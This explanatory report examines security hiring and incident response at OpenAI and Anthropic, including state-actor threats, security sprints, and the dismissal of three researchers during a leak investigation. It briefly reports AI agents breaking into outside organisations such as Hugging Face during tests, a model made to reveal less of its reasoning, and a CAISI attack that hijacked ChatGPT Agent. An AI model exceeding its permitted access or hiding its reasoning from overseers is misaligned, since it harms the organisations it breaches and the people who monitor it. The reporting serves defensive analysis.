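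At a small company, a few people handle all of the security work. Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, told VentureBeat in December 2023 that he spent almost half his time protecting the file that held Claude's weights. Anthropic had about 300 employees, and his small team secured everything from its data to its building.

### Who asks for experience with state-backed attackers

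Anthropic states this requirement more openly than OpenAI. The table gives the wording of six job advertisements and the month each was online. One is for a red-team job at Anthropic, and another is for OpenAI's *Technical Threat Investigator, Threat Intel Engineering*. OpenAI's *Global Detection and Response Lead* manages several teams.

| Company | Job | Month in 2026 | Wording | What the wording describes |
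|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Senior threat intelligence post | February | "especially those targeted by nation state actors" | Contacts a candidate must have |
| Anthropic | Red team | February | "organizations with state actor threat models" | Experience that counts in a candidate's favour |
| Anthropic | Threat intelligence engineer | June | "specific nation-state or advanced criminal threat actors" | Knowledge a good candidate would have |
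| OpenAI | Head of detection and response | June | "tier-1 adversaries" | Attackers the programme should withstand |
| OpenAI | Threat intelligence engineer | July | "nation-state actors and cybercrime groups" | Threats the engineer would face |
| OpenAI | Threat investigator | September | "sophisticated threat actors" | Experience a good candidate would have |

None of seven OpenAI security job advertisements from June to September 2026 explicitly lists experience with state-backed attackers. The difference may be mostly in phrasing, because someone who has investigated "sophisticated" groups for years has probably met some that work for states. The sample is also too small to show what share of either company's security jobs requires such experience.

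The wording suggests that the companies think this experience matters most in threat intelligence, where an analyst has to recognise a group's tools and habits. Anthropic asks for knowledge of particular state groups in that role, but it has accepted people with no security background for detection and response. Anthropic's *Security Engineer* (2025) opened a detection and response job to software engineers with three years' experience and treated security experience as an advantage. It also invited applications from people with five years in detection, response or hunting.

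The Anthropic threat intelligence engineer would earn $320,000 to $405,000 a year, and OpenAI's head of detection and response would earn up to $490,000 plus shares. Few government agencies could match these salaries, so AI developers can probably attract people who learned the work in public service.

### The people in charge

Dane Stuckey has been OpenAI's chief information security officer since October 2024. He previously held the same post at the data-analysis company Palantir. According to Digital Watch's *Dane Stuckey joins OpenAI as it boosts security for AI technologies*, he joined Palantir in 2014 and had worked in digital forensics and incident response for companies and governments. He has therefore dealt with real intrusions, although this background does not show whether any was a long campaign by a state.

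Bloomberg's *OpenAI Brings On Security Executive Dane Stuckey From Palantir* (2024) reported that Stuckey at first shared the role with Matt Knight, whom OpenAI had promoted in September 2024. Two years later, Thibault Sottiaux, who oversees product development, took charge of an initiative to secure OpenAI's internal systems, according to the Reuters report in The Indian Express. A product executive can order engineers to stop building features, which a security chief often can't.

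Clinton came to Anthropic in 2023 after 11 years at Google. He must have joined Google after Operation Aurora, so he would have learned from the defences it built in response rather than from the attack itself. Alex Stamos, Cognition's security chief, investigated Aurora 16 years before he reviewed Cathedral's findings about Anthropic.

### What a real campaign teaches

Everyone in a training exercise knows there is an attacker to find, but in daily work almost every odd event has a harmless cause, and staff who have seen many of these may stop looking. FireEye's team followed up an unfamiliar second phone on an employee's account, and the State Department's analysts investigated an alert from a rule that had given false alarms before. People who have watched a small anomaly turn into a major breach have good reason to keep investigating odd events until they can explain them.

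People who have never faced a state group can also detect intrusions. Andres Freund found the back door in XZ Utils without looking for intruders, because he knew how the system normally behaved and was curious enough to find out why it had changed. Familiarity with an AI developer's own systems may therefore be as useful as having faced a state group elsewhere.

A harder decision is whether to remove an intruder immediately or watch him for a while. Watching can reveal what he wants and which other accounts he controls, but he may steal more in the meantime. Suppose he is sending out a model compressed to 125 gigabytes, and the developer limits outgoing data to 10 gigabytes a day. If the defenders discover him on the first day and watch for three days, he gets another 30 gigabytes, almost a quarter of the file. If they discover him on the tenth day, he needs less than three more days to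 finish, so they have to stop him at once. Defenders therefore need to know how much he has already taken before they decide.

Defenders also need to scope an intrusion, which means identifying every machine, account and credential the intruder controls. Suppose he has a stolen password, two back doors and two applications with their own access to company files. The defenders disable the password and remove the back doors but miss the applications. The intruder notices, uses one application to create another way in, and does nothing for a month, so the defenders think he is gone. They would have done better to prepare without alerting him, look for the applications as well, and cut off all his access within the same hour.

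Midnight Blizzard's extra applications posed the same danger at Microsoft. Experience of earlier intrusions can also mislead investigators. This may partly explain why Microsoft first suspected stolen passwords in the Storm-0558 case, since they are far more common than forged tokens.

It is hard to say how much better experienced teams perform overall, because companies are more willing to publicise intrusions their staff caught than ones their staff missed. The known cases therefore probably make experienced teams look better than they are. Microsoft employed many experienced defenders and still failed to notice Storm-0558. But its knowledge of Midnight Blizzard helped it find that group after about seven weeks, roughly half the median detection time for espionage in Mandiant's cases.

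AI agents may leave defenders less time to use what they have learned. Watching an intruder for a week makes no sense if an agent can go from a leaked credential to stolen data in five minutes. Defenders still need to work out the full extent of an intrusion, since an agent can plant a dozen credentials as quickly as one.

### Staffing changes from 2024 to 2026

New security jobs at AI developers often can't be responses to the recent break-ins they seem to match, because the jobs were advertised first. OpenAI was advertising its insider-threat post by 24 September 2026, six days before staff found the conference-room recorder in the Alfozan case. It was looking for a head of detection and response in June, a month before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

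Some of the hiring had another cause. OpenAI's 2024 advertisement *Technical Insider Risk Investigator* introduced the role by citing a commitment the company had made to the White House. OpenAI appointed Stuckey as security chief six days after it disclosed SweetSpecter's emails and about three months after the press revealed the 2023 breach. No public evidence connects the appointment to either event, and Bloomberg presented it as one of several leadership changes after senior staff left. The disclosure is unlikely to have prompted it, because companies rarely recruit a security chief within a week, though OpenAI had known about the emails since May.

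In 2025 OpenAI dismissed some members of its insider-risk team, which guards the weights and other secrets against employees. Zafar's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft* reported the dismissals, citing The Information. OpenAI confirmed them and said it faced a wider range of threats as it grew. That might mean it wanted people with different skills, or it might be a polite way to describe an ordinary dispute. In December 2025 OpenAI said it had a dedicated insider-risk programme, according to ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*, and in 2026 it was hiring for insider investigations again.

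OpenAI also paid outsiders for experience it lacked. In *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025), it offered research grants for projects including better detection of advanced persistent threats. It also partnered with SpecterOps, a security firm that stages simulated attacks. Coulton's *OpenAI* (2025) reported that in December the company planned a "Frontier Risk Council" to bring experienced defenders into close contact with its own teams.

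The largest changes came in August 2026. One unnamed source told Reuters that Sottiaux had reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to improve security. India TV News' *OpenAI partners with Cathedral to find security flaws* calls them product engineers. TechRadar's *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient* reports that OpenAI asked a quarter of its developers to "set aside some time", which suggests a temporary effort rather than a permanent move to the security team.

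The August effort followed the Hugging Face attack by a few weeks, and the attack was probably one of several causes. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote on 18 August that the incident had added urgency to its work on safeguards. It gave equal weight to early signs that its unreleased model Astra was dangerously good at hacking. But that post is about monitoring and containing models, and in its account of the security sprint, OpenAI credits new models that let staff examine its systems more deeply.

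On 31 August 2026, Anthropic reported a similar shift involving about 150 product engineers. A month earlier, it had discovered that its models had broken into outside organisations during tests. Anthropic's *Security Engineer, Corporate Security* (2026) first appeared in the same period, on 20 August, but the timing alone is weak evidence of a connection.

In early November OpenAI announced another sprint with Cathedral, the start-up that had recently broken into Anthropic. Cathedral's researchers would use OpenAI's models to attack its systems and check that repairs worked. OpenAI also more than quadrupled its average rewards for medium, high and critical flaws, according to KultureGeek's *OpenAI s'allie à d'anciens cyber-agents du DOGE pour renforcer sa sécurité*, and an exceptional discovery could now earn $100,000 before bonuses. Hacktron had received $6,500 for getting into the company's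 main code repository. The Anthropic break-in very likely drew OpenAI's attention to Cathedral, though OpenAI did not give it as its reason for choosing the firm.

Google created the Threat Analysis Group after the Aurora intrusion. OpenAI and Anthropic have still not disclosed as clear an example of an intrusion that led to a new team.

### Engineers who are not security specialists

A product engineer who works on security for a month still lacks a specialist's experience. They may never have investigated an intrusion, and they might overlook a sign that a specialist would recognise. The results of OpenAI's sprint show which parts of the job this inexperience affects.

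OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes a sprint that seems to be the August effort. More than 250 people from the security, product and research departments took part, and the work covered over 100 service areas. OpenAI called it a "code red" and gave it priority over everything except critical business operations.

OpenAI first listed its systems and the people responsible for each. AI models then searched for flaws and combined the results with existing reports. Duplicates made up 37% of the findings. Agents next tried to reproduce each remaining flaw on an isolated copy of the affected system. They reproduced 19.5% of the findings, and the rate of false alarms after this check was under 1%. Some of the findings they could not reproduce may have been real flaws in systems that OpenAI could not yet run in a test environment. Finally, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote the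 repairs, and engineers reviewed the important ones.

OpenAI closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. It had to withdraw about one repair in 200. Follow-up checks found that the company had not yet installed some accepted repairs on all its machines, so an attacker could still have used flaws that the records listed as fixed.

These figures come from OpenAI, in a document that promotes its products, and the company did not publish the number of flaws behind the percentages. They are still reasonable evidence for using product engineers. The engineers who built a service are probably better at judging whether a repair will break it than security specialists who have never worked on it. Repairing flaws is also far too much work for a specialist team alone.

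Engineers reassigned to a security sprint are good at reducing the number of ways into a developer's systems, but finding an intruder who is already inside requires different skills. A sprint might close the hole that a state group used last spring without revealing that the group is still there. A developer therefore still needs threat hunters and investigators, and cannot train them in a month.

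### Preparing for the last attacker

Someone who spent years defending against slow, careful spies may be badly prepared for an AI agent that tries many attacks at once. Clinton told VentureBeat in 2023 that there were "no AI security experts". He looked for excellent security engineers who learned quickly, because chips, clusters and methods changed from month to month. He also expected companies to move from patching software monthly to patching it daily within a year or two. OpenAI's attempt to find and fix flaws continuously suggests he was right about the direction, though the change took somewhat longer.

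OpenAI asks for some of this adaptability in its job advertisements, which mention detecting AI agents that operate across the company's systems. Few veterans can have faced that problem before 2025. Experience with familiar weaknesses is less likely to go out of date, because AI agents still exploit them. A veteran who knows why companies leave old accounts open, for example, is still useful.

AI can also take over defensive work that people do too slowly. Almost every first alert at OpenAI now goes to an AI system before an analyst, and some alarms trigger limited automatic responses, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026). People still make the decisions with serious consequences. The automation should leave specialists more time to hunt for intruders.

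An AI system that screens alerts could also hide the faint signs that experienced analysts learn to recognise. It might have dismissed the second phone registered to a FireEye employee's account as a new handset, without any analyst seeing the alert. A developer can guard against this by having analysts review a random sample of the alerts that the system dismissed. The review would also give new staff some of the practice they used to get from reading routine alerts.

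### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Security staff can also damage the research they protect. In September 2026 OpenAI's investigators called in three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. OpenAI dismissed all three a week later. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives both sides' accounts.

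The dispute was about the reasoning that AI models write out before they answer. The three researchers wanted companies to promise not to build models that hide this reasoning, because people use it to check what a model is doing. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had drafted a proposal for such a promise. Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar one in August. Balesni said OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he had removed company secrets before sharing the text. Korbak was also in contact with Greenblatt, because both were working on the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

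On 1 September The Information reported that a new technique made Astra more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused". Within weeks, the company opened an investigation into the leak. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see the researchers' conversations with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. Some of those conversations used disappearing messages, so the investigators could not read everything.

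OpenAI said it dismissed the three for breaking "clear policies for handling sensitive information", not for raising safety concerns. It said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. The researchers denied ever sharing confidential information outside the company, and said they had received no written explanation of what they had supposedly mishandled. Greenblatt denied leaking anything to The Information.

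Wang said OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access to it, and she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so the reason for the dismissal is unclear.

The public evidence does not settle who was right. In its statement, OpenAI accused the researchers of breaking rules, which is a lesser charge than giving Astra's secrets to a journalist, and nobody has published proof that any of them leaked those secrets. The company did have good reason to investigate, since a rival or a foreign state would want to know a model's design. Korbak called disappearing messages basic good practice in Silicon Valley, and they do protect a conversation from someone who later steals the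 phone, but they also destroy the evidence that could have cleared him.

Korbak said his former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. If he is right, the dismissals may have weakened security as well as research, because a developer relies on employees to admit mistakes and report suspicious approaches. If Wang's account is accurate, she lost her job soon after doing what a security team should want employees to do.

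Developers can reduce the conflict by defining narrowly what is secret and whom employees may speak to. Korbak wants clear rules for contact with outside auditors. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give staff from METR, which tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's own employees may share most information with them but not model architectures, which the company considers especially likely to leak. OpenAI said it had tried a similar arrangement with METR and Redwood, though METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. These agreements let outsiders see sensitive work, but the company still decides what they may publish.

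### Intelligence that companies do not have

A company learns about hacking groups only from attacks on its own systems and from what others tell it. An intelligence service may have read a group's messages or know its next target. Even an excellent security team can't get this information by working harder, so some critics doubt that a private developer could ever defend itself alone against a leading state.

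AI developers can narrow the gap by hiring people whom the government may brief on classified information. OpenAI wanted its head of detection and response to hold a Top Secret clearance or be eligible for one. Its September 2026 job advert, *Personnel Security Specialist*, is for someone to manage employees' clearances and their access to classified programmes. Those clearances are mainly for staff who work on government contracts, so they don't necessarily help the people who defend the model weights. Even when an employee is cleared, an agency will share a secret only if it decides that the company needs it, and the employee usually can't repeat it to uncleared colleagues who write the detection rules.

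Agencies can avoid this problem by passing on practical details, such as the address of a malicious server, without revealing how they learned them. Anthropic's threat intelligence engineer would build relationships with government partners, other companies and industry groups that exchange such warnings. Private exchange is often faster. The tip about SweetSpecter let OpenAI warn its employees, and Google's warnings in the TeamPCP case let cloud providers cancel stolen credentials. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has asked AI developers, security companies and their customers to share confirmed flaws and fixes, so that one organisation's discovery can protect the others.

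Governments can also lend expertise without sharing intelligence. In July 2025, specialists at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites on a customer's behalf. They first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the specialists then combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks the agent, and that the full attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the customer on other websites.

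Developers and the government need to share information about attacks with each other. When OpenAI did not tell the FBI about its 2023 breach, the government missed evidence that might have protected another developer. A company preparing to sell shares or competing for customers has reasons to keep quiet about a breach, so voluntary sharing will probably be least reliable after the most embarrassing intrusions.
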